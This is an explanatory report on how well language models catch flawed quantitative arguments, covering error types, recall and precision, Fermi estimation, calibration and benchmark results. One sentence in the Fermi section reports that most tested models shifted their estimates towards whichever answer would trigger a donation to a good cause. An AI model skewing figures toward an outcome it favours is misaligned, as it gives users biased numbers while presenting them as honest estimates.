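# Can language models reliably detect flawed quantitative arguments in economic and policy writing?

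## What makes a quantitative argument flawed, and what would reliable detection mean?

A quantitative argument uses calculations and assumptions to draw a conclusion from figures. Such arguments are common in economic and policy writing. For example, a ministry might estimate the cost of a grant by multiplying it by the number of households that qualify, or a think tank might divide a budget by a headcount and compare the result with last year's. These arguments can be flawed even when their arithmetic is correct. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read a long report and list possible mistakes, and researchers have begun to measure how many of the real mistakes they find. Most of these tests use scientific papers rather than policy documents, and many used models that newer ones have since replaced.

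### Four places where an argument can fail

An argument can start from a wrong source figure. Suppose a council writes:

> The town has 12,000 unemployed residents. A training place costs £2,000, so a place for everyone would cost £24 million.

If the official count is 8,000, the conclusion is wrong, but a reader can't tell that from the passage alone and has to look up the count.

The arithmetic can be wrong:

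> The grant is £450 a household, and 20,000 households qualify. The scheme will cost £8 million.

The product is £9 million.

The units or the magnitude can be wrong:

> The parking levy raises £3 million a month. The bus service costs £30 million a year, so the levy covers a tenth of the bill.

Three divided by thirty is a tenth, but over a year the levy raises £36 million, which covers the whole bill. Writing "million" for "billion" is a similar mistake, and a reader who knows roughly how large the answer should be may notice it.

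Last, the structure can be wrong, meaning what the writer adds, compares or divides:

> Scheme A found work for 600 of its 3,000 trainees, and Scheme B for 400 of its 1,000. Scheme A is therefore 1.5 times as effective.

Scheme A placed 20% of its trainees and Scheme B placed 40%, so on these figures B did twice as well, provided the two schemes took similar people. Other structural errors include double counting, where a total includes the same benefit twice, and confusing a stock such as debt with a flow such as a deficit.

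A calculator catches the grant error because the passage gives both a calculation and a result, and the two disagree. It doesn't help with the trainee error, because the passage correctly gives 600 ÷ 400 as 1.5. The error is in the choice of calculation, and a checker has to know what "effective" should mean to notice it.

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance for government analysts, makes a similar distinction between verification, which checks that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its purpose. This distinction only loosely matches the one between arithmetic and structure. Verification would have caught the trainee error too if the specification had required a comparison of placement rates. But a reader who has only the finished report often has no specification to check it against.

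Different kinds of errors also require different tools to detect. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted errors into astrophysics papers and tested Claude Opus 4.7 with the same instructions both as a single call and inside a coding agent that could write and run short programs. The agent found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the single call. The agent could also have downloaded the papers that each text cited but never did, and it found only 27% of the misreported citations. Another system, which was required to fetch the cited papers, found 47%, but part of that gain may have come from combining models from three companies.

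### Detection, localisation and correction

*MedErrBench* (2026), a set of test cases built from clinical notes, separates three easily confused tasks. Detection means saying whether a text contains an error, localisation means pointing to the sentence that contains it, and correction means rewriting the text to remove it. In the trainee passage, detection is saying that something is wrong, localisation is pointing to the second sentence, and correction is dividing each scheme's placements by its own number of trainees.

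Detection on its own is a weak test, because a checker can pass it by objecting to everything. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three freely downloadable models thousands of published journal articles and asked whether each contained clear errors of method. The answer was yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles that got a usable answer, depending on the model and the journal. A checker like that will flag almost every flawed article, but its flags give almost no information about which articles are flawed.

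Stricter tests therefore also require the model to locate the error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, counted an error as detected only if the model's review identified where it was and what was wrong. Many studies use "detection" in roughly this sense, so two detection scores may rest on quite different rules. Correcting the error is a further step. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on GPT-5 and reported that it proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

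### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of the real errors that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. As formulas:

recall = real errors flagged ÷ (real errors flagged + real errors missed)

precision = real errors flagged ÷ (real errors flagged + false flags)

Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 claims, 50 of them flawed. It finds 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones.

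| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 30 of the 50 flawed claims, so its recall is 60%. It raises 125 flags, of which 30 are correct, so its precision is 24%. About three flags in four are false even though the checker correctly passes nine sound claims in ten, because sound claims outnumber flawed ones nineteen to one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since the checker judges 885 of the 1,000 claims correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would judge 950 correctly.

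Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that are flawed. If half of the 1,000 claims are flawed, the same checker finds 300 errors and raises 50 false flags, so its precision rises to 86%. Of the 650 claims it doesn't flag, 200 are flawed. Precision measured on a test with many errors won't hold for ordinary documents where errors are rarer.

Whether the checker in the table is reliable depends on its job. An analyst who uses it to suggest problems, and who still reads the report, finds 30 errors in 125 flags, or about one in four. Checking claims at random would find an error in about one in twenty. The analyst can still catch the 20 errors the checker missed while reading the report. For this job, a precision of 24% may be good enough if each false flag takes a minute to dismiss, but it probably isn't if each takes an hour.

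Now suppose an office treats an unflagged claim as approved. Nobody rereads the 875 unflagged claims, so 20 wrong ones go through. The error rate among approved claims is 2.3%, down from 5% before the check, which is an improvement but not enough to justify approving claims unread. If errors fall independently, a briefing with forty approved claims has about a 60% chance of containing at least one wrong one. Recall matters most for this use, but a single overall figure can hide which kinds of error the checker misses. If the 30 errors found were all slips of arithmetic and the 20 missed were all structural, the absence of a flag would be no evidence that a claim's structure was sound.

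Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, recommend focusing on precision when false flags create heavy work and on recall when the aim is to catch every error. Improving one tends to worsen the other. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, illustrate this with a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a one-in-ten chance of including the critical one. Running it ten times makes it likely that the critical error appears at least once, but a person then has to sift through about 100 items to find it.

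### Three ways to test a checker

In the most common test, a researcher inserts errors into a presumably sound text and counts how many the checker finds. Because the researcher knows what the errors are, recall can be calculated directly. The researcher can also choose the kind and severity of each error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. That system made 512 comments in all, but its precision could not be calculated because nobody established how many of the other comments were right.

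Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with this by also running each checker on clean copies of the same papers and having its flags judged. They report "false-positive rates" below 10% for most systems. The term usually means the share of sound items that a checker wrongly flags, which is 10% in the worked example. They use it to mean the share of flags that are false, which is 76% in the example, so their result is better than the usual meaning would suggest. However, AI models did much of the judging, and flags judged ambiguous did not count as false.

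The difficulty of a test built from planted errors depends on how its designer makes and selects them. Litvak's first batch was too easy for the models, and some of the harder errors were made by deleting text. Every system missed the same seven of the final 100 errors, all of which were omissions. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had two models write errors into machine-learning papers and then discarded any error that the same model could find again. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived the filters. GPT-5 was also the best checker, locating 39% of the final errors from both models within ten guesses. A newer model scored 71% on Litvak's test, but the errors and rules were different, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure progress.

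Planted errors can also be defective. When Xi and colleagues had people inspect a sample, 53 of 59 errors from one model and 57 of 59 from the other were valid. They also point out that a paper may already contain a serious mistake, and a checker that reports it can lose credit for missing the planted one. Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in each manuscript so that a careful reader could in principle find the error. The largest doubt is whether planted errors resemble the ones people make. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked raters about 50 contradictions that a model had inserted, and the raters found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, which could make them easier for a checker to detect.

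Using errors that authors later admitted avoids relying on artificial ones. Son and colleagues collected 91 such errors from 83 papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model they tried in May 2025, OpenAI's o3, reached 21% recall and 6% precision. The precision figure is doubtful because they counted every flag that did not match an admitted error as false, although nobody had confirmed that the rest of each paper was sound. They concluded from case studies that further genuine errors were very unlikely. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Bianchi and colleagues, whose checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per published AI paper, most of them real in the sample that people verified. A list of admitted errors can therefore be used to estimate recall on those errors, but it provides only a weak estimate of precision.

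The list is also selective, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed, that the author conceded, and that a notice described specifically enough to use. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, began with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn over critical errors. Only 2,190 had notices that a model judged clear about the error, and 1,225 remained after a manual review. The removed cases included errors that the manuscript alone was unlikely to reveal, such as unreliable raw data or a mistake in a core reference. Wrong source figures are often errors of this kind, so a good score on the remaining papers is little evidence that a model can detect them.

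Someone must also decide whether a flagged error matches the one admitted in the author's notice, and notices are often vague. Zhang and Abernethy had two AI judges compare the same lists of errors from o3 with the notices. One judge found the admitted error in o3's lists for 80% of papers, and the other for 50%.

Teo and colleagues' reviewing system caught more than 70% of planted contradictions that undermined a paper's main claims, but only 16% to 26% of the errors in withdrawn papers, depending on how strictly the judge defined a match. The gap may arise because planted errors are easier to find, or because the system was designed for machine-learning papers and the withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics. Newer models do much better on some admitted errors. Jayaram and colleagues tested 29 equation and proof errors from Son and colleagues' collection. A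 single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them and Google's full tool found 90%, under a grader that accepted any logically equivalent description.

Expert judgement can measure precision on real text: researchers run the checker on ordinary documents and have experts examine each flag. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 flags this way and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They served as the experts themselves, and the flags came from 60 papers in which the checker had already reported something potentially substantive, so the figure may not hold for papers in general. This method cannot measure recall, because nobody knows how many errors both the checker and the experts missed. To estimate recall, the same researchers planted 90 errors in their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Experts also cannot always determine whether a flagged error is real. Thelwall checked by hand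 some of the alleged errors in 30 articles, found two plausible cases, and could not settle either because the issues were too complex.

Surveying users is easier, but it measures whether they find a tool helpful rather than how reliably it detects errors. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors at two computer science conferences, and over 90% called the tool's feedback mostly or very helpful. Only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said that it was mostly or entirely factual. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among users of a public reviewing tool. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and the most common complaints were about false flags and trivial ones. People will tolerate many bad suggestions if they can discard them. Their approval is not evidence about the errors that the tool missed, which are the ones that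 matter when an office assumes that an argument with no flags is sound.

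## Can language models estimate a quantity well enough to check a claim?

One way to catch an error of magnitude is Fermi estimation, which approximates a quantity by splitting it into factors that someone can guess and multiplying the guesses. To check a claim, a person or a model estimates the quantity without using the claimed figure, then compares the estimate with that figure.

Suppose a report about a country of 10 million people says:

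> Free lunches for every primary school pupil would cost £6 billion a year.

Perhaps a tenth of the population is of primary school age, a school year has about 190 days, and a lunch costs about £3:

1 million pupils × 190 days × £3 = £570 million

The claim is about ten times higher than the estimate. The gap doesn't show where a mistake is, and there may not be one, since the report's figure could include the cost of new kitchens. But a gap that large is a good reason to read the calculation.

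Comparing a model's estimate with a claimed figure means little unless the estimate is independent of the claim. A model that has seen the figure may anchor on it. Other parts of the prompt can also shift the estimate. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that most of the models they tested shifted their Fermi estimates towards whichever side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause.

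### How wrong must a claim be to stand out?

Errors in the factors of a Fermi estimate multiply, so researchers usually measure the final error in orders of magnitude. An estimate that is three times too high or three times too low is off by about half an order of magnitude, because the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48.

Take a checker whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. About two-thirds of its estimates fall within a factor of three or so of the truth. Correct claims will therefore often differ from its estimates by a factor of two or three, and it can't treat every such gap as an error. To flag no more than 5% of correct claims, it has to ignore any gap smaller than a factor of about 9.5. With that threshold, its chances of flagging a claim are:

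| Claim is wrong by a factor of | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

This checker usually passes a claim that is wrong by a factor of 3 and almost always catches one that is wrong by a factor of 100. Many structural errors change a result by only a small factor. Counting every benefit twice, for example, only doubles the total. The trainee comparison in the previous section gave a ratio of 1.5 instead of 0.5, an error of a factor of 3. Comparing a month of parking revenue with a year of bus costs produced an error of a factor of 12, which the checker would detect a little more than half the time.

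### How close do the estimates come?

The most widely used test is realFP, a collection of real-world Fermi questions that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. An exact answer scores 1, and each order of magnitude of error costs a third of a point:

score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate ÷ true value)| ÷ 3)

In 2021 the best fine-tuned model scored 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.22 a model would get by giving the same number every time. Liu, Villarreal and colleagues tested GPT-4 in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025), and it scored between 0.47 and 0.50, depending on the prompt. In May 2026 Sentinel, a project building a new set of Fermi questions, ran one of the most capable models available on all 557 test questions. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports an average score of 0.606 but doesn't name the model.

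The median score in that run was 0.737, which corresponds to an error of 3 × (1 − 0.737) = 0.79 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 6. So fewer than half of the answers were within half an order of magnitude of the correct value, compared with two-thirds for the imaginary checker above. If the errors followed a bell curve with this median size, a checker that flagged only 5% of correct claims would have to ignore differences of up to a factor of about 200 between its estimate and the claimed figure.

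Some model answers are marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Sentinel warns that realFP's reference answers are sometimes incorrect, and gives the example of a physics question solved with the wrong formula. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found 29 questions out of 529 on which many models agreed with each other but not with the key. They could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. But removing all 29 questions only slightly changed the models' errors, so bad reference answers don't explain most of the misses.

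Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment is the largest of these tests. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered all 529 questions about 350 times. Depending on the model, between 12% and 34% of answers were within a factor of about 3.2 of the reference answer, and between 30% and 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, had a median error of a factor of 9.

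These models were small by current standards, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and 11 of the 15 had fewer than 15 billion. The researchers turned off the models' "thinking" modes, in which a model works at length before it answers. The prompts also required the final number before the reasoning, so the models had little chance to break the problem into parts before answering. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a frontier model can do with time to reason, although the frontier model in Sentinel's run still had a median error of a factor of 6 after showing its reasoning.

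All 15 models also tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate quantities above a billion, though the strength of the effect varied. At the median of the 15 fitted slopes, a typical estimate is about 13 times too low for a quantity a thousand times larger than the point where the model has no bias. Budget totals often run to billions, so a checker with this bias would tend to flag correct totals as too high. The frontier model had trouble with large numbers too. Its score averaged 0.67 for answers between 1 and 1,000 but 0.53 for answers above a billion, and was lowest, at 0.39, for answers smaller than 1. The number of steps in the reference solution made almost no difference.

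Many realFP questions are deliberately odd, whereas the figures in policy writing are often more familiar. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas tested models on 178 statistics from data on American health, company finance and jobs, such as the average funding raised by a certain kind of company. They calculated many of these for randomly chosen subgroups, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The newest models tested date from spring 2025.

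The study compared the models' estimates with small random samples. For most models, the average error was no smaller than that of a five-observation sample, such as five job adverts drawn at random from the relevant group. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-observation sample on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the job statistics. Five observations can be informative about average cholesterol, which varies relatively little between people, but much less so about company funding, where one firm may raise a thousand times as much as another. Combining o4-mini's estimate with a five-observation sample was still more accurate than using the sample alone about 70% of the time.

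Newer models did well on some statistics of this kind. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The median error was 16% to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, far smaller than the errors on realFP. For GPT-5.2 it was between 37% and 71%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers requested. Many of the answers were percentages, which can't be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so these errors aren't directly comparable with those on realFP. But a checker with a typical error of 20% could often detect a figure that was double the true value.

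On some subjects, the estimates were too inaccurate to check a claim. For percentages from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. A correct claim that 40% of adults have some condition would look doubtful against estimates that low. An analyst can't assume that a model that estimates salaries well will also estimate illness rates well.

Hobor and colleagues found that web search sometimes made models' estimates worse. In a preliminary trial with 25 questions from each dataset, it raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, though the change could have been due to chance. One possible reason for the larger errors is that the researchers had calculated the answers from raw data and no web page stated them, so a search would return figures for similar but different groups.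 Search should help more when a claim concerns a published total, but this trial didn't test that.

### Cement and concrete

A question that Sentinel (2026) wrote for its own collection illustrates how a sensible-looking estimate can go wrong. It asks what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. Sentinel's reference solution starts from cement, the powder that binds concrete together, because official statistics record how much of it the world produces:

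4.1 billion tonnes of cement ÷ 0.35 tonnes of cement per cubic metre of concrete ≈ 11.7 billion cubic metres of concrete

11.7 billion cubic metres ÷ 4.17 trillion cubic metres of canyon ≈ 0.28%

An unnamed model put the volume of concrete at about 0.05% of the canyon's volume, roughly a sixth of the correct figure. Its method was sound. It estimated both volumes and divided the concrete's by the canyon's. Its figure for the canyon, about 4,000 cubic kilometres, was close to the official 4,170, and it used the right density for concrete, 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre.

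The problem was the first input, a recalled figure of 4 to 5 billion tonnes for the world's annual concrete production, which is close to the figure for cement. A cubic metre of concrete weighs 2.4 tonnes but contains only about 0.35 tonnes of cement, so concrete production is nearly seven times larger by weight, at around 28 billion tonnes. The model seems to have used the cement figure for concrete, although cement does not appear in its written reasoning.

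That reasoning included a cross-check, but it didn't help. The model estimated China's production at 2 to 3 billion tonnes and the rest of the world's at another 2 to 3 billion, and the sum matched the total it had recalled. These estimates look like the recalled total split in two, without separate evidence for either half. The model then gave a range of 0.01% to 0.1%, which excludes the right answer.

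If someone had used this estimate to check a report, the correct figure of 0.28% would have looked six times too high, while a figure of 0.05%, reached by confusing cement with concrete, would have looked right. The second case is worse because the check would have seemed to confirm a mistake. It may also be fairly common, if writers and models pick up the same confusions from the same published material.

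In one experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in an estimate and had a program multiply them. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. They concluded that arithmetic was not the main problem. The models chose bad factors, and the product of several bad factors can be further from the truth than a single guess.

### Can a model say how far out it might be?

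Estimates that are typically off by a factor of 6 would still be useful if the model could distinguish the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones. It could then give narrow ranges for the accurate ones and wide ranges for the others, and an analyst would question only the claims that fell outside their range. The ranges must be calibrated for this to work, meaning that 90% of the ranges a model gives with 90% confidence should contain the true value.

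*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models' estimated ranges contain the true value. Its benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 test questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The models tested were all small versions, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. The ranges they gave at 99% confidence contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Raising the requested confidence from 90% to 99% barely helped, increasing the share of GPT-4o-mini's ranges that contained the true value from 63% to 64%.

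The researchers corrected the ranges with a statistical method called conformal prediction, which learns from past misses how much wider future ranges should be:

1. Ask the model for ranges on questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort these distances and, for a 99% target, find the one that about 99% of the questions don't exceed.
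4. Widen every new range by that distance at both ends.

If the distance in step 3 is two orders of magnitude, for example, a range from 100,000 to 10 million becomes one from 1,000 to 1 billion. The corrected ranges in FermiEval contained the true value at close to the stated rate. But almost any claim will fall within a range that spans six orders of magnitude. The correction makes the range reflect the model's uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't improve the estimate itself. It also relies on the new questions resembling those used to calculate it, so a finance ministry would need to calculate its own correction from verified budget figures rather than use one based on school science questions.

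Epstein and colleagues suggest that the ranges are narrow because of what they call the perception tunnel. On this hypothesis, a model has information about a wide spread of possible answers, but each response draws on only one slice of that spread and neglects the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a range that covers the whole slice will contain the truth only 65% of the time, whatever confidence level the prompt specifies. That would explain why the success rate hardly changed between the 90% and 99% confidence levels. If the hypothesis is right, combining the ends of many ranges should recover the full spread, because different responses would draw on different slices.

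There is some evidence for this hypothesis, though the researchers assumed it in their mathematics and didn't test it directly. They built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible power of ten as it began its answer. These ranges contained the truth 85% to 90% of the time, so the model had information about the tails that its written ranges left out. However, the flat success rate would also appear if the models wrote much the same range whatever the prompt asked for.

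More capable models do better, but they are still overconfident about quantities. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 figures that news stories later reported, such as the size of a shortfall in the silver supply. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. They gave a range for each figure, and the target was for 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. No model reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79%, followed by Grok 4 at 76% and GPT-5.4 at 75%. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company.

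| Test | Models | Quantities | Stated confidence | Ranges that held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, October 2025 | Small commercial models | School science Fermi questions | 99% | About 65% |
| Hobor and colleagues, April 2026 | Eleven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Health, personality and job statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | Eleven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Figures in future news stories | 90% | 62% to 79% |

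Oddly, the lowest figures come from the statistics that strong models estimated fairly accurately. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. Hobor and colleagues' example question asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", which in survey work usually means the margin of error from sampling. That margin is tiny for a large survey. Some models may have given it instead of their own uncertainty, which would make their ranges far too narrow. The researchers don't test this explanation. Conformal prediction also brought most of these ranges close to the 95% target.

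Qin and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75% to 68% when their prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level. The size of the answer mattered more. Most models succeeded over 80% of the time when the answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. All the models tended to give wider ranges when their central estimates were worse, so the width of a range gives some indication of how accurate the estimate is. Renda and colleagues found that the link between confidence and accuracy held for health statistics, but not reliably for finance or jobs.

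Results are more encouraging on a related skill, estimating the probability that one's own answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well overall as the one human tester. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence for an answer was easy to find, while GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Neither test had models give a range around a quantity, so it isn't clear how well the newest models would do that.

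### Why doesn't asking many times help?

If one estimate is unreliable, an analyst might ask thirty times and take the average. This often works with crowds of people, because some guess too high, others guess too low, and their errors partly cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič designed their experiment to find out whether it works with models. They split the error of each answer, in orders of magnitude, into three parts:

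error = overall bias + item error + residual

The overall bias is the model's average error across all questions. The item error is the additional error on a particular question, and it is the same every time the model answers that question. The residual is the part of the error that varies from one answer to the next.

Averaging a model's repeated estimates reduces their random scatter but not the error they share. Suppose a city runs 1,000 buses and a model, asked thirty times for the number, gives answers between 15,000 and 25,000. The average is about 20,000, which is still 20 times too high.

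How much this matters depends on the relative sizes of the parts. Let A be the variance of the item error and B the average variance of the residual. The share of the variance that repeated answers have in common is:

ρ = A ÷ (A + B)

For the median model on realFP, ρ was 0.906. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent estimators that a team of N is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

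For a team of 30, this is 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 ÷ 27.3 = 1.10, so thirty answers from the same model are worth barely more than one. Equivalently, if the total variance is 1, averaging thirty answers cuts the residual part from 0.094 to 0.003 and leaves the other 0.906 unchanged.

Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical absolute error by a median of 1.7% across the models, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had scattered evenly around the true value on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The answers were generated separately and their residuals were uncorrelated, but their distribution was centred on the wrong value, so averaging removed little of the error.

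Letting the models see each other's answers didn't help much either. In the debate experiment, five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own over two further rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, and for most models at least three of the five copies ended with the same number on at least half of the questions. But the item error didn't change, and the total gain over a single answer was 2.1%, with fifteen times as much generated text. In a second set of runs, copies that revised without seeing any other answers improved at least as much. So agreement after this kind of exchange is no sign that a figure is right, though the experiment has little bearing on debates in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

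Using different models helped somewhat more. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes thirty different models worth about 1.65 independent ones. Teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made from copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 combinations was significantly better than a team of copies of the single most accurate model. On this evidence, picking the best model matters more than assembling a varied group.

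These results all come from small models that weren't allowed to think first, and a frontier model might make fewer of the errors that every answer shares. Nobody has repeated the experiment with frontier models, but several studies have measured how much their errors overlap on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It estimates that consulting all three is worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula above gives 1.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found that six frontier models judging which of two responses was better were worth about 1.9 independent judges. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as different versions of Gemini did.

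*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they tended to give the same answer more often if they were more accurate models. An analyst who gets the same estimate from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini therefore has much less evidence for it than three independent estimates would provide.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best groups of forecasting models were both accurate and varied, and that Grok 4 was especially valuable because its forecasts were less like those of the other frontier models. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges was only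 0.07. An open-weight model could therefore provide a better second opinion than another frontier model, as long as it is accurate enough.

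## How many errors do language models find in long documents?

In 2024 a study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchenware prompted many people to throw away their spatulas. Its authors estimated that a contaminated utensil would pass on 34,700 nanograms of one retardant in a day of cooking and serving. As Slashdot reported, they compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's safe level, 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight, for an adult weighing 60 kilograms. They worked out the limit as:

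7,000 × 60 = 42,000

The correct product is 420,000. The mistake made the exposure look like 83% of the safe limit when it was 8%. Joe Schwarcz of McGill University noticed the error, and the journal issued a correction, according to a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *how did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024).

The episode led Steve Newman, a software engineer, to start the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to find out how many errors language models can detect in scientific papers. The project's page describes the kitchenware mistake as one "that even an AI reviewer could catch". That seems fair, because the calculation shows both factors and the wrong product, so asking a model to check the arithmetic should expose it. The same request wouldn't raise the blog post's concern that median intake is a strange quantity to use for a public health risk. The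 people most at risk are presumably those whose intake is far above the median.

### Tests that leave out the easy errors

Most errors in a long document are harder to find than a multiplication mistake. In November 2025 Xi and colleagues released FLAWS, a set of 713 machine-learning papers, each with a planted error that undermines one of its main claims. They gave each paper to five models as a PDF and asked for up to ten suspect passages, most serious first. A model scored if any of its passages matched the text containing the error, even if it flagged that passage for the wrong reason.

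| Model | Found with first guess | Within three | Within ten | Passages it typically listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9% | 19% | 39% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 35% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 23% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 22% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 20% | 4 |

Much of the gap between models in the ten-guess column comes from how many passages each model listed. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually stopped after four, so it gained almost nothing from being allowed six more. The models were much closer together with three guesses each.

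All of these scores would have been higher if the researchers had kept every error the models wrote. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, and a fresh copy of GPT-5 screened out most of them as too easy, leaving 1,722. Removing those that didn't fit cleanly into the papers' source files left 1,358. The researchers then told GPT-5 that a paper contained an error and asked it to find the passage. It found 726 of the 1,358, and they discarded those as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro found nearly half of its own errors at the same stage. So the 39% in the table is a score on errors that the model that wrote them had already missed once, whereas ordinary documents would contain easy errors too.

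In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of the surviving errors it had written, although it had missed all of them during screening. The final test's more lenient matching rule explains some of this. The rest is probably variation between runs. If so, a single pass misses errors that the same model could find on another try. GPT-5 found 44% of the errors that Gemini wrote.

*SciReview*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also selects difficult errors, but people write them. An expert takes a research text, their own or another expert's, and inserts a few conceptual errors that look plausible in context and matter to the conclusion. The rules exclude errors that a reader could settle by looking up a fact. *SciReview* then sorts the errors by difficulty, based on tests with several leading models. GPT-5.4 had an average recall of 62%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus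 4.6. No model found every error in more than one of the texts. The 62% isn't comparable with GPT-5's 39% on FLAWS, because the texts, errors and filters all differ.

### Which errors do models find most often?

The test closest to policy writing is FinED-Bench, which uses financial documents such as research reports, tender announcements and regulations. The benchmark, from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), contains 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 errors of 15 types. GPT-4o wrote the errors based on examples from finance experts, and five experts checked the results.

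GPT-4o was also the best of the models on the main test, which may owe something to its having written the errors. Its recall was 67% and its precision 38%. The researchers combine the two in a score called F1, which lies between them and closer to the lower one. GPT-4o's F1 was 52% for surface slips such as impossible dates, 47% for errors that take financial knowledge to notice, and 38% for errors of reasoning. The individual types vary much more:

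| Type of error | Example | GPT-4o's recall | GPT-4o's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible date | April 31 | 91% | 43% |
| Wrong unit | A water project planned to last 180 hours, not 180 days | 90% | 74% |
| Contradictory dates | Bids open the day before the deadline for submitting them | 80% | 39% |
| Missing number | A land area with no figure | 74% | 55% |
| Inconsistent numbers | A tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another | 60% | 9% |
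| Calculation error | Parts that don't add up to the total | 22% | 6% |

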